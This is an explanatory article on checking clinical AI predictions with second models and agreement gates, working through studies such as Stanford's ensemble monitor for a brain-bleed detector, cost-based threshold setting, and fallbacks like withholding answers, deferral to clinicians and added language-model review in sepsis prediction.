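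*Second Opinion Matters* (Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the company Sully AI that combines several models' answers into one. One model reads the question and chooses relevant medical specialties. Other models, each instructed to act as a specialist in one of these fields, give a probability for every possible answer. The software averages these probabilities and adds a bonus for answers that the models rank highly. A final model reads the combined probabilities and the specialists' reasoning, then answers.

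On 500 difficult medical exam questions, the system answered 61.2% correctly, compared with 53.0% for the best single model. That is a large gain, but other researchers have found that combining models often doesn't help. Chen concluded that combining them rarely beats the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, unless something in the question shows which model to trust. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Sully's final model may have an advantage because it can weigh the specialists' reasons as well as count their votes.

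The bonus for agreement is harder to justify as a measure of confidence. Suppose three models each give pneumonia a 70% probability and the alternative 30%. If the software counts each model's ranking in full and sets the bonus scale to 1, the published formula raises the average from 70% to 87%. That may be about right if the models' errors are largely unrelated, but it is too high if the models all learned the same mistake. Kumthekar and colleagues report that, on exam questions, the system's confidence matched its accuracy well when confidence was high. They don't report accuracy separately for questions where the specialist models agreed and questions where they disagreed, and they had not tested the system in clinical practice.

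### Studies that separate agreed from disagreed answers

The most useful evidence comes from *data extraction*, in which a model reads a document and fills in a form. People can check each entry against the document, so researchers can measure whether agreement predicts accuracy.

In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models from different companies extract 22 facts from each of 91 research articles on brain imaging. When all four agreed, their answer matched the experts' answer 85.8% of the time. The figure fell to 52.7% when three agreed, and to 29.6% when two agreed and the others each gave a different answer. The table breaks these results down by how difficult the researchers had judged each type of fact to be, with the number of answers in brackets.

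| Models that agreed | Easy facts | Medium facts | Difficult facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.6% (524) | 73.2% (365) | 38.1% (21) |
| Three | 83.5% (85) | 56.8% (155) | 16.7% (90) |
| Two, with the others different | 72.7% (11) | 34.4% (131) | 23.5% (179) |

An easy fact that three of the four models agreed on was more likely to be right than a fact of medium difficulty that all four agreed on. A label reading only "all models agree" would therefore mislead readers about both. This comparison uses strict matching. When reviewers also accepted answers with the same meaning, 95.3% of unanimous answers were right overall.

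In *Clinical Intent Extraction*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) used three models for a task closer to hospital work, finding planned actions in clinical notes, such as "repeat the blood count in two weeks". The software automatically accepted a record if the models agreed on five main fields, including the type of action and its target, and sent the others for human review. It accepted 26% of 10,011 records.

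In samples from each group, the reviewer's decision matched the models' answer for 88.4% of the agreed records and 60.4% of the others. Agreement was clearly informative, but with a mismatch rate of 11.6%, about 300 of the 2,613 automatically accepted records would contain an error.

The five fields did not include the timing of the action. The models agreed on timing in about 90% of cases, but in a sample that the reviewer checked, only 45% of the times they had entered were right. All three models tended to add a time when the note didn't give one. A hospital that relied on their agreement could have follow-up dates that no doctor had chosen.

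The 88.4% may also be too high. The main reviewer was a computer science student who saw the models' answer already filled in, along with a short passage of the note, and may have accepted some plausible mistakes. The models also received the same hints from earlier annotations of the notes, which could have made them agree more often.

Some disagreements are only differences in wording. *From API to Action* compared four companies' models on reports of 67 clinical trials. When the models named the body part a treatment targeted, they agreed less than half the time, yet their average accuracy was between 93.7% and 98.9%. A gate that compared exact words would have raised mostly false alarms.

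Developers can use another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it will also make mistakes. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) used one on reports of children's kidney biopsies, and it was wrong on 28 of 300 comparisons. If the judging model treats two different diagnoses as equivalent, the gate can label a prediction high-confidence even though the models disagreed.

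### What to ask a vendor

A hospital considering a "second AI opinion" should ask the vendor:

- **Which models and versions give the two opinions?** The vendor should say whether they share a base model, whether either learned from the other's answers, and whether the second opinion is just another run of the first model.
- **What does the second model see?** If it reads the first model's answer, or a summary that the first model wrote, it may repeat an error or miss a fact that the summary left out.
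- **How often is the primary model right when the two agree, when they disagree and overall?** The vendor should give the number of cases behind each figure and report each task and type of answer separately.
- **Who decided which answers were right?** Clinicians should have done so without seeing either model's answer.
- **How does the software decide that two written answers match?** The vendor should report how often it treats different answers as the same, and the reverse.
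- **What happens when a company updates one of the models?** The measured reliability applies only to the versions tested, so the hospital needs notice and new results before the change.

The vendor may not know how its suppliers trained their models. The hospital can still run both models on past cases with reliable diagnoses and count how often their wrong answers match in the cases both got wrong. To estimate how often they would match by chance, it can repeatedly shuffle the second model's wrong answers among those cases and recount the matches. If the wrong answers match in nearly all of those cases, and far more often than after shuffling, the hospital should treat the two models as one.

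Measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer takes a fairly large sample. If both models are wrong on the same 5% of cases, 1,000 cases will provide only about 50 joint errors. The questions also need at least three possible answers, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

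## Setting the threshold: five models checking a brain-bleed detector

A gate with two models and a yes-or-no question has no threshold to set, because the models either agree or they don't. If several models check the primary model, the hospital has to decide how many must agree for a prediction to get a high-confidence label, and how low agreement must fall before the doctor sees a warning. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) works through that decision for a commercial product that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The team built its system, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), at Stanford's radiology department. The study came out as a preprint in May 2025 and in *npj Digital Medicine* that October.

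### How EMM checks a closed product

The primary model is an FDA-cleared detector whose maker doesn't disclose its design or training data. For each scan, it gives a yes-or-no answer and marks any suspicious slices. Most ways of estimating a model's uncertainty require its weights, training data or intermediate calculations, and a hospital that buys a commercial product gets none of these.

EMM needs only the scan and the detector's answer. Five other neural networks each give a yes-or-no answer for the same scan, and the software counts how many match the detector's. The team set different thresholds for yes and no answers from the detector.

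| Detector's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five agree | Three or four agree | Two or fewer agree |
| No bleed | All five agree | One to four agree | None agrees |

Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports that the doctor sees these levels as green, yellow or red.

Disagreement from three networks is enough to cast doubt on "bleed", but "no bleed" gets a warning only if all five disagree, even though missing a bleed is usually the worse mistake. The team chose the thresholds from radiologists' feedback and the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. They wanted the green group to be clearly more accurate than the detector's average and the red group clearly less accurate. This approach doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. The article describes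 no separate set of scans for choosing the thresholds, so the reported results may be slightly too favorable.

The five networks have different designs, but all learned from one public collection of 18,370 head CT scans, so they probably count for fewer than five independent checkers, as Choi and colleagues found for models that outline organs and tumours. The detector's maker may have used the same collection. The collection's licence allows only academic and non-commercial use, but the Stanford team had no way to find out whether the maker had used it. They therefore also tested an open-source detector, retraining it on half of the collection and training EMM on the other half. The results were similar.

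### What full agreement was worth

The team tested EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, of which 1,315 (45%) showed a bleed.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree | 1,479 | 138 | 91.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 65.1% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 79.7% |

If only unanimous predictions get the high-confidence label, the label covers 55% of cases, and accuracy on those cases is 91.5%, about 12 percentage points above the detector's overall accuracy. Agreement was clearly informative, but 138 of the detector's 592 errors, about 23%, still passed with full agreement. Fang and colleagues report these shared errors as 4% of all scans (the figure calculated from the counts is closer to 5%), but a hospital that wants to know what share of the detector's errors the gate will miss needs the 23% figure.

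The shared errors mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Of the 138 errors, 117 were missed bleeds and 21 were false reports of a bleed. In a smaller set of 281 scans that the team labelled in detail, when a bleed was present, the volume of blood was the most important predictor of full agreement.

Other detectors also have trouble with small bleeds. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested products from four companies on 436 emergency scans in Seoul. Each product missed 17% to 35% of the small bleeds and none of the large ones. If a hospital replaced the five networks with other companies' products, those products might therefore still share many errors.

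Splitting the Stanford counts by the detector's answer shows that one green label can't serve for both.

| Detector's answer | Right when all five agree | Right when at least one disagrees | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 of 653 (96.8%) | 151 of 190 (79.5%) | 783 of 843 (92.9%) |
| No bleed | 847 of 964 (87.9%) | 697 of 1,112 (62.7%) | 1,544 of 2,076 (74.4%) |

A unanimous "no bleed" was less reliable than an unchecked "bleed" because the detector found only 783 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of 60%. By comparison, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, measured a sensitivity of 81.5% for a commercial detector on 48,208 scans at Emory University, well below the 93.6% reported when the FDA cleared it. EMM's five networks might add less to a better detector, which would leave fewer errors for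 them to find.

### One checking model or five

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of networks and the amount of training data. To compare versions of EMM without fixing a threshold, they calculated the share of the detector's errors that EMM flagged and the share of EMM's flags that were real errors at every possible threshold. The area under the resulting curve summarises both. A second measure did the same for correct predictions that EMM left unflagged.

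On the first measure, EMM improved as the number of networks rose from one to four, then levelled off. On the second, it was still improving at five. The article plots these gains but doesn't give figures for them in the text, so a hospital can't easily tell whether they justify running four more networks. However, five networks give six levels of agreement, so a hospital can choose a different cut-off for each answer and each department.

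More training data generally helped, but the benefit tailed off after about 10,000 scans. A later policy brief by some of the same researchers, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that it levelled off earlier, at about a quarter of the collection, or some 4,600 scans. Large networks trained on only 918 scans generally did worst. But when only 5% of the test scans showed a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans did best. The team attributes this to the large networks having adapted too closely to their training collection, where 41% of scans showed a bleed.

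A hospital without thousands of labelled scans could try rerunning the commercial product on altered copies of each scan. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026), Le, Paschali and colleagues from the same Stanford lab made 18 copies of each scan, using changes such as rotation, added noise and a simulated lower radiation dose. They then learned how much weight to give the model's probability for each copy. For brain bleeds, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency fell from 5.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

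That method still needs some labelled scans. Le and colleagues used 2,174 for brain bleeds, and they tested it on models they had trained themselves to stand in for commercial ones. The method also didn't make the models consistently better at telling scans with a bleed from scans without one. Like asking a language model the same question repeatedly, it can't reveal an error that the detector makes every time.

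### Accuracy gained against false alarms

A warning helps only if the errors it catches justify the time spent on false alarms. To study this trade-off, Fang and colleagues resampled their scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% showed a bleed. They assumed that a radiologist reviewed every prediction in the decreased-confidence group and corrected every error. The gain in accuracy is the relative increase in the share of "bleed" or "no bleed" answers that are correct.

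| Detector's answer | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 |

The team concluded that flagging "bleed" answers was worthwhile at every prevalence, but flagging "no bleed" answers was worthwhile only at 30%. At 15% and 5%, the detector's "no bleed" answers were already right 93% and 98% of the time, so there were few missed bleeds to find and more healthy scans that could set off a false alarm.

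The two percentages aren't on the same scale, though. The gain is relative to the detector's accuracy on one kind of answer, while the false-alarm rates match the published counts only if they are shares of all scans. The last column of the table converts the gains to shares of all scans too. At 30% prevalence, for example, the detector labels about 795 of 1,000 scans "no bleed" and is right about 84.7% of them. A relative gain of 3.4% raises that to 87.6%, which corrects about 23 errors. A false-alarm rate of 1.1% means 11 false alarms in the same 1,000 scans.

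On this scale, the case for flagging "bleed" at 30% prevalence looks much weaker. It corrects about 8 false reports of a bleed but raises 9 false alarms, each of which casts doubt on a real bleed. The case for flagging "no bleed" at 15% looks stronger, since many radiologists would accept 13 unnecessary reviews to catch 11 missed bleeds. Concluding that flagging "no bleed" wasn't worthwhile means assuming that a missed bleed is roughly no worse than an unnecessary second look.

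### The corrections were assumed

No radiologists used EMM in the study, so its gains in accuracy assume that every review ends in the right answer. The flagged scans include subtle bleeds that people also miss. In the Swedish comparison of three commercial products, the first radiologist missed 24 of 176 bleeds and the second missed 8. Järlevi and colleagues also assumed ideal behaviour when they combined the products with human readers, but they called the result an upper bound and expected some decline in practice.

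The study's baseline also makes the warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. It compares the detector alone with the detector plus a review, but a radiologist normally reads the whole scan anyway and would find many of the missed bleeds without being warned. If radiologists would find 80% of them, EMM's warnings could prevent at most about 5 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans at 30% prevalence, instead of 23, with the same 11 false alarms.

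A trial would be needed to show what the warnings add to ordinary reading. No trial of EMM seems to have been published yet, and no other group seems to have replicated the work. Stanford Medicine has announced a partnership between the lab and Radiology Partners, a US radiology company, to develop tools for evaluating and monitoring AI.

### Why a threshold may fail in another department

Prevalence changes what each colour means, as it does for positive and negative answers. The table applies the Stanford results to 1,000 scans at each prevalence, assuming that the detector and the five networks each perform the same on bleeds everywhere.

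| Prevalence | "Bleed" is right when all five agree (green) | "No bleed" is right when none agrees (red) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 32% |
| 15% | 87% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 79% |

Suppose a hospital sets its thresholds in an emergency department where 30% of scans show a bleed, then uses them in an outpatient clinic where 5% do. In the emergency department, a red warning on "no bleed" means the detector is probably wrong. In the clinic, the same warning appears on answers that are right about four times in five, and doctors may learn to ignore it. The green label on "bleed" fails more dangerously because it still indicates high confidence when a third of the answers are wrong.

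A department's name is a poor guide to how many of its scans show bleeds. The preprint's audit of 8,935 scans found bleeds in 34.8% of inpatient scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. Yet Carey gives 30% as the emergency figure, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* associates the gains on "no bleed" answers with emergency departments. If the audit is right, the 30% results apply to Stanford's inpatients, and its emergency department is closer to the 5% row. The emergency figure was 4.5% in the Swedish study and 12% in Seoul, so a hospital has to count its own bleeds in each department.

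The table could mislead even with the right prevalence, because resampling changes the number of bleeds but keeps the same mix of large, small, fresh and old ones. Chavoshi and colleagues found that their detector caught 86.8% of acute bleeds but only 66.8% of chronic ones, so a clinic that sees more old bleeds could have more missed bleeds than its prevalence suggests. The 2026 policy brief also reports that EMM's performance varied by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in the training data or differed between the training and test scans.

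### Choosing a threshold from costs

A hospital can set better thresholds if it decides how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the cost of leaving an error uncorrected and *F* the cost of a false alarm, measured in the same unit, such as minutes of a radiologist's time. Let *r* be the chance that a warning leads to a correction that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If a share *p* of the predictions in a group are wrong, flagging the group is worthwhile when

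p × r × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by *pF* gives a simpler test:

(1 − p) ÷ p < rM ÷ F

The left side is the number of false alarms per error flagged, and the right side is the largest number the hospital should accept.

The hospital applies this test separately to each answer and each level of agreement. It shouldn't pool the levels, because a group with many errors can hide that the next group adds mostly false alarms. For "no bleed" answers, the Stanford results imply these numbers of false alarms for each missed bleed flagged.

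| Prevalence | None of the five agrees | One to four agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 15% | 1 | 10 | 34 |
| 5% | 4 | 33 | 113 |

Suppose a hospital judges a missed bleed to be as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews and estimates that a warning would prevent 40% of the misses it flags. It should accept up to 20 false alarms for each missed bleed flagged (0.4 × 50). At 5% prevalence, it should flag "no bleed" only if none of the five networks agrees, which is Stanford's threshold. At 15%, it should flag every "no bleed" that isn't unanimous. At 30%, even the unanimous answers include enough missed bleeds to justify a review, so the hospital shouldn't label any "no bleed" high-confidence.

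If the hospital instead thinks that a warning would save only 10% of the missed bleeds, it should accept 5 false alarms for each missed bleed flagged. Stanford's threshold is then correct at 15% as well as 5%, and at 30% the hospital should flag every answer that isn't unanimous. The choice of threshold depends heavily on *r*, which the Stanford study assumed rather than measured.

*r* may also fall as warnings become more common. At 15% prevalence, flagging every "no bleed" that isn't unanimous would flag about 417 of every 1,000 scans, and radiologists are unlikely to give all of those a careful second look. A hospital could first decide how many extra reviews its radiologists can manage, then flag groups until it reaches that number, starting with those that have the fewest false alarms per error.

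The harms of missed errors and false alarms need to be estimated separately for "bleed" answers. An uncorrected false report of a bleed can lead to unnecessary monitoring, and Järlevi and colleagues warn that withholding blood thinners from an older patient because of one can do severe harm. But a false alarm here is a warning attached to a real bleed, and it could lead a doctor to dismiss the bleed. If the chance of that is more than slight, *F* is much higher for "bleed" than for "no bleed", and the hospital should be slower to flag "bleed" answers. Stanford's thresholds instead flag "bleed" answers more readily. That may still be right at 5% prevalence, where flagging "bleed" corrects about 8 errors for each false alarm, but it is harder to defend at 30%, where it corrects about one.

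Once the costs are settled, the hospital should choose the thresholds on one set of local scans and measure the results on another. The Stanford lab did this with a different monitoring method, which compares each scan's features with those of scans the vendor's detector correctly called clear. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that the detector alone found 64% of bleeds in the test scans. Adding the monitor, with thresholds chosen on separate validation scans, raised this to 75%, or 81% with a looser setting, and moderately increased false positives.

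## Deciding what to show when the models disagree

The threshold determines which predictions lose the high-confidence label. The hospital then has to choose what the clinician sees in those cases. The simplest option is to show the primary model's answer with a warning, as one of the two displays in the 2021 heart-failure recommender did. The table lists six alternatives.

| What the screen shows | What the clinician has to do | When it fits |
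|---|---|---|
| The second model's answer, with a warning | Decide how far to trust it | Local tests show that the second model is right more often on this kind of disagreement |
| Both answers | Choose between them | The clinician can check the point in dispute, for example by looking at the scan |
| No answer | Decide without the software | Clinicians already make this decision well, and a wrong suggestion could do serious harm |
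| A guideline or simple score | Apply a standard rule | The rule's advice is safe whichever model is right |
| A request for more data | Order a test or wait, then look again | A quick test could settle the question, and the patient can safely wait |
| Referral to a specialist | Hand over the question and wait for a reply | A specialist is available and can use information that the models lack |

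The chest X-ray in the pneumonia example is both guideline advice and a request for more data. It suits that case because it is a sensible next step whether or not the woman has pneumonia.

A hospital can count how often a model's answer or a simple score is right. Withholding an answer, ordering a test or calling a specialist is harder to judge, because the hospital has to follow the patients to their final diagnoses and count the delays along the way.

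### Why the second model is a poor fallback

For a yes-or-no question, showing the second model's answer when the primary model's answer is in doubt usually makes the advice worse.

Suppose the primary model is right for a share *a* of all patients, the second model for a share *b*, and both for a share *r*. The primary model alone is then right for *a* − *r*, and the second model alone for *b* − *r*. Exactly one model is right in every yes-or-no disagreement, so those two groups make up all the disagreements, and the primary model's lead is

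(a − r) − (b − r) = a − b

The overlap, *r*, cancels out. However many errors the models share, the primary model is right in more disagreements than the second model, by exactly the difference in their overall accuracy. The table shows this for 1,000 patients and the accuracies used earlier, 85% and 80%. The first row assumes that the models' errors are unrelated.

| Both right | Disagreements | Primary model right | Second model right | Second model's accuracy on disagreements |
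|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 290 | 170 | 120 | 41% |
| 740 | 170 | 110 | 60 | 35% |
| 800 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

In every row, the primary model is right on 50 more patients than the second model. The second model is right on at most 41% of the disagreements, so choosing between the two answers at random would do better. A hospital that always used the second model's answer when the two disagreed would in effect replace the primary model, since they give the same answer everywhere else, and its accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%.

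This result covers all disagreements together, and the second model may still be right more often than the primary model in one kind of disagreement. In the first row, suppose the primary model outputs "no pneumonia" in 100 of the 290 disagreements, and the second model is right in 70 of those. The second model is then right in only 50 of the other 190. Using its answer in just those 100 cases would correct 70 errors and introduce 30, raising overall accuracy from 85% to 89%. The hospital should confirm a pattern like this on new patients before relying on it.

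A fallback guideline or simple score needs the same test. A score that is right for 750 of the 1,000 patients could be right on all 290 disagreements, or on as few as 40 if it is right for all 710 of the other patients. Its overall accuracy is therefore almost no help in estimating its accuracy on the disagreements. To improve on the primary model's answer, it has to be right on more than 170 of the 290, or 59%. The only way to find out is to test it on the disagreements, and even 290 of them leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

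### When there are three or more possible answers

If the models choose among several diagnoses, the primary model's lead is still *a* − *b* as a share of all patients, but the disagreements now include a third group in which both models are wrong.

If a primary model is right for 60% of 1,000 patients, a second model is right for 55%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong for 180 patients. If they give different wrong diagnoses for 108 of those, they disagree on 598 patients in total. The primary model is right for 270 of the 598 (45%), the second model for 220 (37%), and neither for 108 (18%).

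When the models disagree, the primary model's answer is now wrong more often than right, although it is still more likely to be correct than the other model's. Showing both answers would leave out the correct diagnosis for nearly one patient in five, and a doctor who treated the screen as a choice between two options could miss it. This favours a fallback that can identify a diagnosis neither model gave, such as a further test or a specialist's opinion.

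### Switching to another model for selected cases

A weaker model can be a useful fallback if the software can identify when to use it. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) trained a rule to decide when to pass a text from a small language model to a larger one. The first task was to recognise sentences that describe a harmful drug effect. BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, was right on 94.8% of 500 sentences. GPT-5-nano, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was right on 83.4%.

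The paper also reports that choosing the right model every time would have given 96.8% accuracy, which implies that GPT-5-nano alone was right on 10 sentences and BioBERT alone on 67. The larger model was therefore right in only 13% of the 77 disagreements. BioBERT's lead of 57 sentences accounts for the 11.4-point difference in accuracy between the two models.

Kondadadi and Ortega's rule estimates the chance that BioBERT is wrong from BioBERT's uncertainty and from features of the text, such as its length and phrases like "caused by". It doesn't use GPT-5-nano's answer. The rule sent 7% of the sentences to GPT-5-nano and raised accuracy to 95.8%, whereas sending 7% at random lowered it to 93.8%.

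The result is encouraging, but the improvement over BioBERT is 5 sentences in 500, which could be due to chance. The paper's error analysis also lists 36 remaining errors, while an accuracy of 95.8% would leave only 21 of 500 sentences wrong.

On a second task, classifying treatment outcomes in hospital discharge summaries, the combined system was right on 98.6% of 279 cases. GPT-5-nano alone was right on 96.8%, and the small model on 94.6%. The reference labels came from two other language models, and the researchers kept only the 84% of cases on which those two agreed. An expert checked 139 of the labels and accepted them all. But excluding the disagreements probably removed many of the ambiguous cases for which a hospital would most need a fallback.

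Software can also switch to a fallback algorithm when the primary model's output breaks a known rule. Fidon (2023), in *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, used this approach to outline structures in MRI scans of fetal brains, which vary greatly with age and disease. Fidon based the rules, called "contracts of trust", on radiologists' expectations about anatomy.

Unlike disagreement, impossible anatomy is evidence against the primary model in particular. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. However, this trigger misses errors that look anatomically plausible, because they don't break any rule.

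### Withholding the answer: the COMPOSER sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment can save lives. COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, estimates the risk of sepsis every hour from a patient's vital signs, blood tests and other records. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model withholds some predictions.

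Before giving a score, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data aren't similar enough to the examples, perhaps because many test results are missing, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate". The hospital must then decide what to show, as it would if two models disagreed, even though no second model is involved.

The team developed and tested COMPOSER on records from 515,720 patients in two US health systems. COMPOSER withheld about 20% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld in the period when a warning would have counted. COMPOSER also raised 77–85% fewer false alarms than the baseline models, but those models also lacked some of its other features, so the indeterminate label may explain only part of the reduction.

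Shashikumar and colleagues wrote that it was "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low risk score. They suggested dividing these cases by cause, so that missing data, for example, could prompt an order for more blood tests.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the hospital version of COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it alerted nurses to patients whose score exceeded a threshold. It would apparently have sent no alert for an indeterminate patient, just as for a low-risk one. If a system shows nothing when it has no answer, staff can easily take the empty screen as a sign that the patient is at low risk.

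Showing every indeterminate result would create a different problem, because there would be so many. In the emergency departments of the 2021 study, COMPOSER withheld about 15% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis. At that rate, a department with 50 patients at any one time would get seven or eight indeterminate results an hour, or about 180 a day. An unobtrusive mark beside the patient's name might be a reasonable compromise, with a request for tests only if data are missing.

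Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch of COMPOSER with 1,152 afterwards. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, which is 17% lower than the 11.4% a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. The share of patients who received the full recommended sepsis care rose to 53.4%, against a predicted 48.4%.

The mortality result is weaker than it first appears. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point improvement comes from the model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study wasn't randomised. The hospitals also introduced the whole system at once, so the study can't show whether withholding predictions helped anyone.

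### Bringing in new information

A later version of COMPOSER uses a fallback that reads something the primary model can't. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model that reads the clinicians' notes. The system works as follows:

1. If COMPOSER's risk score is 0.75 or higher, the system raises an alarm.
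2. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it.
3. A separate calculator uses those signs to rank the possible diagnoses.
4. The system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

In past cases, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases detected fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. The results were similar when the team ran the system live on 754 emergency visits.

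The language model would have made a poor replacement for COMPOSER, because it found only 34% of sepsis cases when working from the notes alone. A hospital choosing a fallback by overall accuracy would have rejected it, but it was useful in that role because it dealt only with doubtful scores and had information that COMPOSER lacked.

Asking for more data is similarly appealing, but the software needs a way to determine when to stop waiting. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows an emergency medical conversation and repeatedly chooses whether to wait or commit to a diagnosis. In a test on 60 conversations, the model was right 70% of the time after hearing 30% of the conversation, compared with 62% for a clinician. By the end, the clinician was right 90% of the time and the model 80%. The model's suggestion was therefore most useful early on, and continuing to show it after the clinician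 had learned more could have done harm. The clinician rated the model's sequence of decisions helpful in 35 conversations and harmful in 20.

Some guidelines already have a category for doubtful cases. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international treatment guidelines, for example, distinguish "probable" from "possible" sepsis. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into these two groups. A hospital with two sepsis models could treat a disagreement as "possible sepsis" and follow the guideline's recommendations for that category, though the study didn't test this.

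### Learning when the clinician does better

Referral is based on the assumption that a person will do better than the software on cases that are difficult for it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested that assumption in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023), using CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. CoDoC needs only the primary model's confidence score, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product.

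1. The developer collects past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the result of a biopsy or other definitive test.
2. For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because there may be few patients with the disease.
3. The hospital decides how much weight to give to finding disease and how much to avoiding false positives. CoDoC then identifies the range of scores where clinicians do better.
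4. For a new patient, the clinicians decide if the score falls in that range, and the AI decides otherwise.

CoDoC refers a case to clinicians only if their past decisions on cases with similar scores were better than the model's, a check that an agreement gate doesn't make.

The researchers replayed past screening decisions for 25,856 women in England. CoDoC could either find more cancers than ordinary double reading (71.0% against 67.6%) or find about as many while recalling fewer women (41 per 1,000 instead of 48). In the second setting, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

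The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using records from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of them but didn't improve the two most accurate. To find out whether any rule based on confidence could have worked, the researchers fitted CoDoC to the test data and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a referral system.

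All these results come from simulations. The clinicians made their decisions during ordinary work, and they might read cases differently if the software sent them only difficult ones. The savings also depend on letting the AI decide the remaining cases without a human reader. In decision support, where a clinician sees every patient anyway, each referral adds work.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds the choice of whether to show the radiologist the AI's answer. The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. On average, the AI was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9% and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. A rule that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI. When the rule could also send the radiologist the AI's answer,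 accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

Such a large gain from choosing among three nearly equal options needs confirmation. The researchers had to merge the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, and they simulated the AI-assisted readings in their two larger datasets. Surprisingly, a rule based only on the condition, with no information from the X-ray, did as well as any other. If that result holds up, a hospital may be able to decide for each condition whether to show the AI's answer alongside a referral.

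The software can also give reasons. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model passes uncertain cases to a clinician with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. The clinician can check those reasons, but the paper warns that busy clinicians are often reluctant to spend time on exchanges with AI.

### Checking that the fallback appears when it should

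A fallback is no use if the software fails to select it. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this failure in small language models that choose one option from a fixed list. The data were requests to virtual assistants, banking queries and general-knowledge questions. None were clinical, so the error rates don't carry over to hospitals, but the testing method does.

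Each model had to sort a text into one of fifteen categories or a fallback called "Other". The researchers presented every text twice, once with its correct category on the list and once with that category moved into "Other", which was then the right answer. They also described "Other" in two equivalent ways, either by listing what it included or by excluding the categories on the list.

One model, Intern, had correctly classified 329 of the general-knowledge questions in a separate test. With the second description of "Other", it was right on 97.9% of these when their category was on the list, but on only 23.1% when the right choice was "Other". It could recognise a question's topic and still fail to choose "Other" when no listed category fit.

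Such failures would not have shown up in two measures that a hospital might put on a dashboard: how often the software makes the same decision when its instructions are reworded, and how often it falls back unnecessarily. In a further experiment, the models had to decide whether to answer quickly or defer to a slower, stronger model. Two of them always answered quickly, so they were perfectly consistent and never deferred unnecessarily, but they missed every case they should have deferred.

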